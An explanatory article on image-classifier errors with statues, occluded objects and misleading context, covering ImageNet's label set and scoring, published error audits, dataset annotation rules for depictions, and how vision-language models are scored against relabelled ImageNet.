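# Why image classifiers confuse statues with people and miss hidden or context-dependent objects

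## What an image classifier decides, and the images that defeat it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more labels, such as "tabby cat", "fire engine" or "lemon", from a list called the label set. The people who build the classifier fix this list in advance. Photo libraries use classifiers to make pictures searchable, and closely related programs detect pedestrians in front of cars. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, programs that calculate with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on pictures that people have already labelled.

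Neural networks do very well on the standard tests, but they have long failed on pictures that a person understands at a glance. They label a statue as a living man, for example, or miss a cat whose tail sticks out from behind a curtain. Often the right answer was not among those the program could give, so it helps to check which answers were available before calling such an error a failure of vision.

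### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, gives the example of a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. Each pixel needs three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the picture takes 1.44 million numbers. Nothing in the grid marks where a cat stops and a sofa begins, and all the pixels change if the camera moves a little.

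The simplest classifier has a separate row of weights for each label, with one weight per pixel value. To score a label, it multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The lecture's toy picture has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier labels the picture a dog, although it shows a cat. A modern network first runs the pixels through many layers of calculation, but it usually still ends with this step, which produces one score per label.

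Scores can be any size, and they can be negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of label $i$, $K$ is the number of labels and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph shows a bronze statue of a horse and rider on a stone plinth in a town square, with a fountain behind it. The classifier has only three labels, sorrel (a chestnut-coloured horse), pedestal and fountain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 (invented for this example). The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns "sorrel".

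The 0.67 is a share of a fixed total, not a two-in-three chance that there is a horse in the square. The classifier divides the whole total among the three labels even if none of them describes the picture well. "Statue" gets no share because it isn't one of the labels, and neither does "none of these" unless somebody has put it on the list. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities, as would −8, −9 and −10. The 0.67 therefore means that "sorrel" scored one point higher than "pedestal" and two points higher than "fountain".

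Training uses the same probabilities. For each training picture, the classifier receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reference label, the answer that human annotators recorded (papers call it ground truth). If the annotators recorded "sorrel" for the statue photograph, the penalty is 0.41. If they recorded "pedestal", it is 1.41. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Whether the horse is alive enters the calculation only through the labels, and the classifier can use any feature of the picture that reliably raises the right score, which is the starting point for several explanations of the failures.

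### ImageNet and its thousand labels

The three labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000-label version has been the standard classification test since 2012. That version has about 1.28 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of the yearly contest built the collection. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Then they paid online workers to check, one category at a time, whether each photograph contained an example of it. They allowed no category that includes another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" category.

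Each photograph has exactly one reference label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. This causes an obvious problem. A picture with the reference label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier has no means of telling which of the two the annotators had in mind. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. With $C_i$ for the reference label of picture $i$ and $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$ for the guesses, the top-5 error over $N$ pictures is

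$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where $d$ is 0 if the guess matches and 1 if it does not. One match among the five is enough. Top-1 error is the stricter version, the share of pictures whose reference label is not the first guess. If the annotators recorded "pedestal" for the statue, the classifier above makes a top-1 error and no top-5 error.

Both measures count all mistakes equally. The organisers also tried a third, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Russakovsky and colleagues report that all three ranked the methods in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used top-5 error alone. That is a sensible way to pick a winner, but the final percentage doesn't show whether a program can tell a bronze statue from a person.

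Hugging Face, a company that hosts data and models, lists all 1,000 labels in its *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. None of them is "person", "man" or "woman", and only three name people: ballplayer, groom (as in bridegroom) and scuba diver. The list also has no "statue" or "sculpture". The closest labels are objects such as pedestal, fountain, obelisk and totem pole.

The list includes some imitations, such as teddy bears, piggy banks and jack-o'-lanterns. It also includes triceratops, and because the animal is extinct, every picture in that category has to show a skeleton, a model or a drawing. Most other things on the list have no separate label for their likenesses, so whether a bronze horse counts as a "sorrel" depends on the instructions the annotators had.

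A standard ImageNet classifier cannot confuse a man with a statue of a man, because neither is among its 1,000 labels. Given a bronze general, it might return "military uniform" or "pedestal", and given the general himself, it might well return "military uniform" again. It can, however, confuse a horse with a statue of a horse, as in the worked example. Confusing people with statues is mainly an error of other systems, including object detectors, captioning systems, which write a sentence about a picture, and the vision-language models described below. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, and "person" is one of the 200 categories in ImageNet's separate detection contest. What is said here about ImageNet classifiers applies only to the 1,000-label version. The full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people, according to Hugging Face, so a classifier trained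 on those could make more kinds of mistake.

### What each kind of model can output

Convolutional networks dominated the field from 2012 until about 2020. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so edges can combine into textures and textures into parts. A pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the winning entry of 2012, a network with five convolutional layers and about 60 million weights. The network's only output is one probability for each of 1,000 labels, computed by a softmax.

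Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaced the sliding filters with a transformer, a design from language processing. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches 16 pixels across, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each patch draw on every other, however far apart they are. A convolutional network has the picture's two-dimensional layout built into every layer, while a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data. As before, a final layer gives one score per label, and a new label set requires a new final layer and more training.

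CLIP-type models have no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a second network does the same for the text. Each training step compares every picture in a batch of $N$ pairs with every text, which gives $N^2$ pairings. It moves the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs closer together and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs further apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives roughly a billion pairings per step.

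To classify images with such a model, the user writes a list of labels. *CHiLS* (2023), a paper on choosing better label sets for CLIP, gives the standard wording as "A photo of a" followed by the category name. The model compares the picture's embedding with that of each sentence and picks the label whose sentence is closest. The user can add "statue" to the list, but if they forget to, the model can still label a horse statue in a town square "sorrel", because it ranks only the sentences it is given.

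A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is a language model that also takes pictures as input and answers in text. Early programs for answering questions about pictures chose from a list. One shown in a Georgia Tech lecture combined an embedding of the picture with an embedding of the question "How many horses are in this image?" and ran a softmax over a fixed set of frequent answers. Current models typically run the softmax over fragments of words and write the answer one fragment at a time, so they can answer "a bronze statue of a man on horseback" or say that the picture is too dark to tell. These open-ended answers are harder to score, because they may change with the wording of the question and someone has to decide whether to accept "monument" for "statue".

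### The pictures that cause trouble

Stanford's CS231n course, in its second lecture, lists lighting, clutter, occlusion and context among the standard challenges of image classification, but the list does not include depictions or relationships.

A depiction is a statue, toy, drawing, photograph or screen image of a thing. A system confuses a depiction with the real thing when it reports a man in a picture of a life-size bronze seated on a park bench. The reverse also happens, when a street performer in silver paint stands still and the system reports a statue. A system can make either mistake only if the wrong answer is one of its possible outputs, and it is hard to count the mistake against it unless the right answer is too.

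Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it, as when a cat is partly behind a curtain. A person may still recognise the cat from the visible parts, because they know what the rest of a cat looks like. ImageNet includes such pictures, since its organisers encouraged workers to accept photographs regardless of occlusion. For tasks that need boxes around objects, the organisers told annotators to enclose only the visible parts, because people disagree about where the hidden parts are.

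In other pictures, little of the object is visible even though nothing blocks it. For example, a photograph shows a bright circle on a dark stage, but the lamp casting it is above the top edge of the frame. A person recognizes a spotlight at once. There seems to be no established term for pictures like this, in which the object shows mainly as light, shadow or outline and the viewer has to infer it; "spotlight-type case" is only a description. ImageNet has a "spotlight" label, so the right answer is available to a plain classifier, but it may have no visible lamp on which to base that answer.

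Context means everything in a picture other than the object to be named. It usually helps, because a blurred shape on a kitchen worktop is more likely to be a toaster than an animal. But context misleads when it suggests the wrong label. If a rowing boat is on a trailer in a supermarket car park, everything around it suggests a car, even though the boat is well lit and in full view.

Relationships between objects are a different problem, because a program can name every object correctly and still misdescribe the picture. For example, it might caption a photo of a man carrying his bicycle up a flight of stairs as "a man riding a bicycle". A classifier with a list of object names cannot make this mistake, because it has no way to express how the objects are related. CLIP-type models can make it if the user supplies both the correct and incorrect captions for comparison, while captioning systems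 and vision-language models can make it without being given either.

A photograph may belong to several of these kinds at once, as when a statue is shown at dusk, half behind a tree and lit from below. The score on a standard test does not show which difficulty, if any, caused an error. When the reference label is "fountain" and the program answers "sorrel", it may have mistaken a bronze statue for a live horse, had no label for what it was shown, or named one object in the square while the annotators named another. Someone has to look at the picture to find out which of these happened.

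## What researchers found by reading the mistakes one by one

In 2014, Russakovsky and the other organisers of the ImageNet contest examined individual mistakes made by GoogLeNet, the convolutional network from Google that won that year. They also had people take the same test and compared the two sets of mistakes.

### A person takes the ImageNet test

A person taking the test has to choose from the contest's 1,000 labels, which hardly anybody knows by heart. The organisers therefore built a web page that showed one test picture next to the full list. They grouped related categories, such as motor vehicles, and put 13 training pictures beside each name to show what it covered. The annotator could scroll or search the list, and clicked on five labels, the same number of guesses that the network had.

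Untrained people found labelling the pictures extremely hard, mostly because they never considered the right label, so the comparison uses people who practised first. The main annotator labelled 500 pictures for practice and then 1,500 randomly chosen test pictures. Each picture took about a minute on average, though identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several.

This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues give a one-sided p-value of 0.022, which means that if the two were equally good, a human lead this large would occur by chance in about one sample out of 45. Their test loses some information because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of pictures. The published totals imply that only the annotator was right on 72 pictures, only GoogLeNet was right on 46, and both were wrong on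 30. Comparing just the 118 pictures on which they differed gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the evidence for the annotator's lead is somewhat stronger than the paper reports.

Only one person has the lead over GoogLeNet. A second annotator practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 with a top-5 error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same sample. Almost half of those errors came from not spotting the right label in the list, which has more to do with memory than with eyesight. The two annotators also tended to miss different pictures. Of the 204 that both labelled, there were only five that both got wrong.

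### The bow, the swing and the quill

Russakovsky and colleagues then inspected the main annotator's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102, and estimated how many errors each cause explained. The last row below shows the errors left after subtracting the other rows.

| Cause of the error | GoogLeNet | Main annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Several listed objects in one picture | 24 (24%) | 12 (16%) |
| Small or thin object | 22 (21%) | 0 |
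| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 (13%) | 0 |
| Abstract representation | 6 (6%) | 0 |
| Similar species or breeds | 7 (7%) | 28 (37%) |
| Annotator unaware of the label | – | 18 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures | – | 4 (5%) |
| Wrong reference label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Everything else | about 25 | about 9 |

Statues fall in the "abstract representation" row, which also covers paintings, sketches, plush toys and computer renderings. The paper's examples are a 3D rendering of a robotic scorpion, a night photograph in which someone drew the shape of a bow with a light source, and a child on a swing shown only as a shadow on the ground, so the label has to come from the outline. The scorpion is a depiction in the ordinary sense, but the swing is a spotlight-type case, and the bow is arguably both. The 6% therefore covers more than statues, which the paper doesn't count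 separately.

One picture shows a person holding a quill, with a few feathers barely visible near the hand. A viewer can infer that the feathers belong to a quill because people hold quills that way. GoogLeNet had trouble with such pictures, and the organisers filed them under small or thin objects. But they also describe the quill as mostly hidden and recognised from context, so the picture combines three difficulties and is counted under only one.

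Russakovsky and colleagues mention heavy occlusion among the miscellaneous causes instead of giving it its own row. The same group includes extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, collages and containers that a viewer can identify only by reading the text on them. They report that people coped better with all of these, but give no numbers.

They ended with a forecast. Networks might get over filters, rotations and collages relatively easily, they thought, while abstract representations might prove "more elusive".

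### How much six pictures can support

Six errors out of 102 is a small basis for a forecast. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 2% to 12%. None of the person's 76 errors were of this kind, but that is still compatible with a true share of about 4%. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the difference than for its size. If the person and the network were equally prone to this kind of error, the network would make all six in only one sample out of 64.

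The 6% is a share of GoogLeNet's errors, not its error rate on abstract representations such as statues and sketches. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,500 pictures contained them, so that rate is unknown. GoogLeNet's six errors would be a 100% error rate if there were only six such pictures, but 10% if there were 60, which is somewhat worse than its overall 6.8%.

The organisers sorted the mistakes themselves, and this also took judgement. For example, a small plush toy in a filtered photograph could fit into any of three categories. This doesn't make the forecast unreasonable. To test it, later researchers would have had to keep the category and count its mistakes again on better networks, but they mostly did not.

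### Many of the mistakes were not mistakes

Later researchers first found that a large part of the errors came from flaws in the test itself. In *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017) combined five networks into one classifier with an error rate of 3.29%, about half of GoogLeNet's. They chose 400 of its errors at random. An observer looked through all of them, proposed five categories and then sorted the images into these categories.

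Only 130 of the 400 mistakes (32.5%) were plainly wrong predictions. In 79 cases (19.8%), the reference label was wrong; for example, annotators had called a flute an oboe. In another 87, the labelled object was there but inconspicuous, and the classifier had often named something more prominent. In 61, its answer meant nearly the same as the reference label. The remaining 43 were hard even for people, such as a bandage that looks like bacon. Lee and colleagues thought the classifier had worked as it should in the 227 cases where the label was wrong, the object was inconspicuous, or the answer was a near-synonym.

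This two-page study had one observer and no category for depictions or occlusion. Most of the plainly wrong predictions came from pictures with distorted lighting or motion blur, so image quality was still causing errors three years after the organisers' 2014 forecast that it would be among the easier problems.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, used a panel of five reviewers instead of a single observer. They studied ViT-3B, a vision transformer with about three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They tested it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures for which experts had already recorded every acceptable label they could find, so naming a second object in the picture did not count as an error. ViT-3B still made 676 apparent mistakes.

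The panel reviewed all 676 mistakes. When members disagreed, they discussed the case, and sometimes a detail that one person had noticed changed the outcome. In one picture, ViT-3B had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model with the same style of number plate, so the answer was correct. The panel removed 298 mistakes from the list because the model's answer was right or unclear or the reference label was at fault, leaving 378.

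Vasudevan and colleagues judged about 40% of those mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the labels. In one, ViT-3B labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Careful review therefore removes many errors from the count, but obvious ones remain. The researchers also rescored the best human from an earlier study on 1,000 pictures. ViT-3B scored higher overall, 97.8% to 97.4%, but the person scored higher on objects, which exclude animals and other organisms, 99.0% to 98.1%.

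Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar pattern in a much larger count. The study ran 66 public classifiers, all trained on ImageNet labels, on the 50,000 validation pictures. All 66 failed on 1,892 pictures. Human relabelling gave a clear verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong reference label. Another 26% had a correct label but contained several listed objects. Only 204 pictures, or 11%, had a correct label and just one listed object.

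Guo decided which labels were wrong using *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators drew new boxes around the objects in every validation picture. They boxed only objects that stand out on first viewing. They had first tried to box everything, but for tiny objects recognisable only from context, the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. The rule is sensible for a general test, but Guo counts a label as wrong if its object has no box, so a picture like the one with the quill could count as mislabelled even though the quill is there. An older relabelling, made by a different procedure, gives an even higher share of wrong labels (69%), so the boxing rule probably doesn't explain most of the result. Still, it may have removed some of the hardest pictures from the count.

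### Where the statues and hidden objects went

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted their 378 remaining mistakes into four categories, none of which is specifically for depictions or hidden objects. Confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, made up 64.0%. In another 14.3%, the picture contained something outside the label set and ViT-3B gave the nearest available label, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious correlations, mostly surroundings that suggest an absent object. The last 7.9% were unusual examples of their class, including a stove that ViT-3B labeled a hamper. A toy or a statue could fall into any of the last three categories, depending on which label the model predicted.

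Similar species and breeds caused just 7% of GoogLeNet's errors in 2014, but that figure isn't directly comparable with ViT-3B's because the scoring changed. GoogLeNet was allowed five guesses per image, so it could guess five breeds of terrier, while ViT-3B was allowed only one. The larger share of these errors for ViT-3B is therefore not enough to show that networks had solved the strange pictures and were left with the dog breeds.

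The errors most similar to the quill case are those where the surroundings misled the model. ViT-3B labelled a picture of a mouse, a desk and a monitor "desktop computer", though the picture showed no computer. It also gave the label "dishwasher" to a picture without one. The reviewers looked up the ten pictures that the network represented most similarly, and eight of them showed cluttered dishes with the dishwasher out of view. The model also called a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel, and the ten most similar pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

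A panel can't do this for hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, therefore wrote a program that applies the same categories, and ran it on the errors of 962 models. It tries the mildest explanation first:

1. Does the answer mean the same as the reference label, or include it?
2. Does it name another object that is in the picture?
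3. Is it in the same group of lookalikes as a correct label? The researchers had made 161 such groups by hand.
4. Does the picture contain a similar thing that has no label? The program compares it with training pictures and tries out related names from WordNet.
5. Is the picture on the panel's list of untypical examples?
6. Do the answer and a correct label often occur together, as skis and ski masks do?

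The program counts any remaining mistake as an unexplained failure. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73.1% of the others. Most of the agreement was on lookalikes. Of the 52 errors the panel attributed to spurious correlations, the program placed only seven in that category, so its figures for misleading context may be unreliable.

Peychev and colleagues found that the share of unexplained failures falls as models become more accurate. This is encouraging in general, but it doesn't show whether the 2014 forecast was right. The program can't recognise an untypical example by itself, so it relies on the panel's list, which covers only pictures that the strong models of 2022 got wrong. If an older network fails on a plush toy that ViT-3B recognised, step 5 can't explain the error, and the output wouldn't mark the toy as a depiction.

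Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, came closer, because they described the pictures without regard to what any model had answered. For each of the 50,000 validation pictures, an annotator saw three typical pictures of the same class and ticked the ways in which the new one differed. There were sixteen choices, among them "style" (a sketch, for instance), "object blocking" and "person blocking". The researchers then reduced the ticks to one main factor per picture and computed

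$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio for occlusion was a little over 2, so the model misclassified roughly a third of pictures with partly hidden objects, compared with 16% of all pictures. Unusual texture and unusual subtypes of a class raised the error rate about as much. The factors ranked in much the same order of difficulty across some 200 models of different designs. The best models of the time seemed to handle unusual styles and objects blocked by a person about as well as other pictures, but they still did worse on objects blocked by other objects.

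This seems to answer the forecast, since sketches caused less trouble than occlusion, but the numbers are small. Style was the main factor in only 44 of the 50,000 pictures, person blocking in 60 and object blocking in 80. With 80 pictures, a ratio of 2 means about 26 errors instead of the expected 13. "Style" also refers to the look of the whole image, which is ordinary in an ordinary photograph of a bronze horse. An annotator comparing that photograph with three of live horses would more likely tick texture or colour, so the texture results may include statues. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors that troubled the best models, so some of the extra errors on blocked objects may come from mistakes in the labels.

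Volkov and colleagues had to decide questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They gave such objects their usual label and added a mark, "rendition", for toys, drawings and other artificial likenesses. They marked reflections in mirrors and water separately. With these annotations, researchers can divide a classifier's errors on depictions by the number of depictions, which was impossible with the 2014 table. None of the five marks covers occlusion.

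### Reading the mistakes of vision-language models

Researchers have begun to audit vision-language models in the same way, and some of the apparent errors again come from the reference labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) selected pictures on which the August 2024 version of GPT-4o disagreed with labels that trained annotators had just corrected. The annotators reviewed the pictures again without knowing the source of each answer. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Other errors resemble those of earlier classifiers. For a picture containing a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, both GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-VL answered "scuba diver".

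An auditor also has to explain what a model's description leaves out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) uses follow-up questions to do this. If the description omits an important object, the researchers ask the model whether it can see something near a named landmark, and then what that thing is. If the model can name the object, the paper counts the omission as a failure to judge what matters in the scene, rather than a failure to see it. But the question reveals where to look, so a model that overlooked the object the first time may get credit for having seen it.

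The error analysis in *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, lists mistakes about occlusion and ordering as one of five recurring kinds. It describes models that reliably name objects and colours but fail when they have to combine several visual cues. The same mistakes often appeared in both large commercial systems and small open ones.

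## Mistakes in the labels and in the scoring

A detector that labels a statue as a person has made an error only if the dataset's annotators did not count statues as people. Annotation instructions on this differ between datasets, and some have no rule for statues.

### Posters, toys, mirrors and statues

PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in finding 20 kinds of object, including people, cars and horses. Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, reproduce the guidelines that the contest's annotators followed in 2011. They labelled objects seen in mirrors, and labelled objects in pictures, posters and signs "only if they are photorealistic". The entry for cars reads "Include toys that look just like real cars, but not 'cartoony' toys." Under these rules, a detector would lose marks for leaving out a person in a photographic advertisement at a bus stop, even if it did so because it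 recognised the advertisement as paper.

The guidelines have no entry for statues, so an annotator could reason from the toy cars that a lifelike bronze statue counts as a person, or decide that it obviously doesn't.

Annotators labelled a partly hidden object only if they could still tell what it was. They marked it as occluded if something hid more than 5% of it, and they also labelled silhouettes they could recognise. If less than 10–20% of an object was visible and its class was uncertain, they left it unlabelled. A lone tyre might belong to a car or a truck, so it got no label, but a lone foot counted as a person. The hardest cases are therefore missing from the test, and if a detector correctly identified a car from its tyre alone, the scoring would count that as a false alarm.

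Open Images, a collection of about nine million pictures, takes a different approach, documented in *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*. Its annotators attach marks to the boxes they draw. "IsDepiction" means the box shows "a cartoon or drawing of the object, not a real physical instance", and "IsOccluded" means the object is "occluded by another object in the image". Someone training a pedestrian detector can then discard the depictions, while someone building a photo search can keep them. A statue of a man is presumably not a real physical instance, but the definition mentions only cartoons and drawings. The definition of "IsOccluded" sets no threshold, so a chair with 3% of its seat covered could be marked as occluded in Open Images but not in PASCAL VOC.

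The "rendition" mark that Volkov and colleagues introduced when they relabelled ImageNet in 2026 explicitly covers sculptures.

| | PASCAL VOC 2011 | Open Images | ImageNet relabelling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | No rule | Depiction mark seems to apply | Usual label, marked "rendition" |
| Toy | Toy cars only if realistic | Depiction mark seems to apply | Usual label, marked "rendition" |
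| Cartoon | Not labelled | Labelled, marked as depiction | Usual label, marked "rendition" |
| Mirror image | Labelled | No special mark | Usual label, marked "reflection" |
| Partly hidden object | Labelled if identifiable; marked above 5% hidden | Labelled, marked as occluded | Labelled if it stands out; no mark |

A classifier that answers "sorrel" for a bronze horse is correct under the 2026 ImageNet rules, even though a person would probably call the picture a statue. Researchers can also leave such objects out of the scoring, so that naming them doesn't affect a model's score. A reported rate of confusion between statues and people is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rule the researchers used.

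### One label for a picture of many things

A more basic problem is that ImageNet gives each picture only one label, even when the picture shows several objects. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph with a groom and a woman in a gown in the foreground. The reference label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them, so a classifier that answers "gown" makes a top-1 error. Allowing five guesses can be too lenient, because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle and a classifier that can't tell them apart can name all five.

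To find the other correct answers, Shankar and colleagues collected the first guesses of 72 ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 on 40,683 pictures. Three of the researchers spent three months marking each of the 182,597 distinct guesses right or wrong. Of the ImageNet validation pictures, 18.2% had more than one correct label, and those had 2.3 on average. When any correct label counted, the classifiers scored a median of 8.9 points above their top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below their top-5 accuracy. Their ranking hardly changed, so the old scores were still a fair guide to which classifier was better.

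This method can't find an object that all 72 classifiers overlooked, because it never came up for review. This matters little for a laptop on a desk, but more for a half-covered cup behind it. In the same year, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had several annotators look at each of 10,000 pictures for *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They found several valid labels in 21.6% of the pictures, according to Volkov and colleagues.

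With only one recorded label per picture, a viewer who recognises everything and names one of the valid objects at random would have a top-1 accuracy of about 90%. The viewer would always be right on the 81.8% of pictures with one valid label, but would match the recorded label a little less than half the time on the rest. Real viewers don't choose at random, but a classifier that scores well above 90% has probably also learned which object the annotators tended to record.

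Better labels did not remove every weakness of the classifiers. Shankar and colleagues also tested five people, all co-authors, on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by closely following the original procedure. The people's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets. The accuracy of the best network, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, even though the researchers had checked the labels of both sets in the same way.

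### Three ways to ask the same question

Kisel and colleagues compared three ways of getting an ImageNet label out of a vision-language model:

1. In the open-world task, the model names what it sees without a list. A few sample answers in the prompt set the level of detail. A program then compares the embedding of the answer with the embeddings of all 1,000 labels and picks the nearest.
2. In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses between four labels.
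3. In the closed-world task, the prompt contains all 1,000 labels, and the model has to copy out the one that best describes the main object.

GPT-4o's score depends heavily on the options it is given. On a sample of 625 pictures with their original labels, the August 2024 version scored 99.6% on multiple choice when the three wrong options were random. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options came from the typical confusions of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, and 74.7% with the full list. Random options are often so unlike the picture that the model needs only a rough idea of what it shows. Researchers have had similar arguments about the wrong options in tests of relationships between objects.

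Models given the full list of labels sometimes give an answer that isn't on it. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of pictures, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. For one suspension bridge, Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge". Earlier researchers had counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead matched them to the nearest label, as in the open-world task, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%. Neither way of asking was best for both models. LLaVA-OneVision scored higher without a list, at 62.0%, while GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the list and matching but 70.9% without a list.

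The order of the pictures also affected GPT-4o's accuracy. The researchers sent it ten pictures per request to save money and computing time. When all ten came from one ImageNet category, its accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because it tended to repeat the same label for the whole batch. The researchers used a random order after that.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels

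Kisel and colleagues also asked trained annotators to relabel all 31,250 validation pictures from 625 of the 1,000 categories. The annotators recorded every object they found from the category list. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of these labels or a near-synonym, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer".

| Annotators' finding | Pictures | Share | GPT-4o | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
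| One valid label, the original | 16,177 | 51.8% | 86.12% | 96.37% |
| One valid label, not the original | 1,894 | 6.1% | 38.28% | 26.82% |
| Several, including the original | 10,756 | 34.4% | 86.74% | 96.35% |
| Several, without the original | 1,078 | 3.5% | 37.66% | 30.80% |
| No valid label | 1,345 | 4.3% | counted as correct | counted as correct |

37.9% of the pictures had several valid labels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.40% under the original labels to 82.36% under the new ones, while EVA-02's fell slightly, from 90.13% to 90.04%. The gap between them narrowed from 13.7 points to 7.7.

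Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent weakness of vision-language models comes from bad labels and bad scoring. That is fair, but more than half of this gap, about ten points, remains on the pictures in the first row, where the old and new annotators agreed on a single label.

EVA-02 gained nothing because it had learned from labels that people collected in the same way as the test labels, so it could also learn the labellers' habits and mistakes. The annotators replaced the original label with others on 2,972 pictures. Based on the published overlap between answers that were right before and after relabelling, EVA-02 had given the rejected label on about 1,800 of these pictures (61%) and GPT-4o on about 1,130 (38%). The old test counted these answers as correct, which raised EVA-02's score more than GPT-4o's.

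The same applies to pictures with several objects. If annotators usually labeled a certain kind of office photograph "desk", a classifier trained on their labels learns to answer "desk". A vision-language model may name the monitor instead. That answer was wrong under the old labels but is correct under the new ones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much of ImageNet it includes, but the model's results suggest that it depends much less on these labels.

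There are several reasons to be careful with the 7.7-point gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02. One is that pictures without a valid label counted as correct whatever the model answered, which raised every model's score. Excluding those pictures changes the gap only slightly, to 8.0 points, with GPT-4o at 81.6% and EVA-02 at 89.6%.

The quality of the new labels is a bigger worry. The annotators saw 20 suggestions from a model while they worked, which helped them remember the categories but may also have influenced their choices. When they later reviewed the single-label pictures whose labels GPT-4o had disputed, they judged their own correction completely wrong in about half the cases. That review was also biased, since GPT-4o's answer was one of the candidates and a tired annotator may well accept a plausible suggestion.

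The annotators also skipped most wildlife, except for dog breeds and species that are easy to recognise. As a partial check, the researchers used 159 pictures of weasels and their relatives that an expert had relabelled. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, overtaking EVA-02's, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. The original labels for these animals were unusually bad, so this result is weak evidence about other wildlife. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared in March 2026. The researchers used it because problems with OpenAI's interface kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably. GPT-4o's scores shouldn't be used to estimate how well later models would do.

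### Relabelling everything, again

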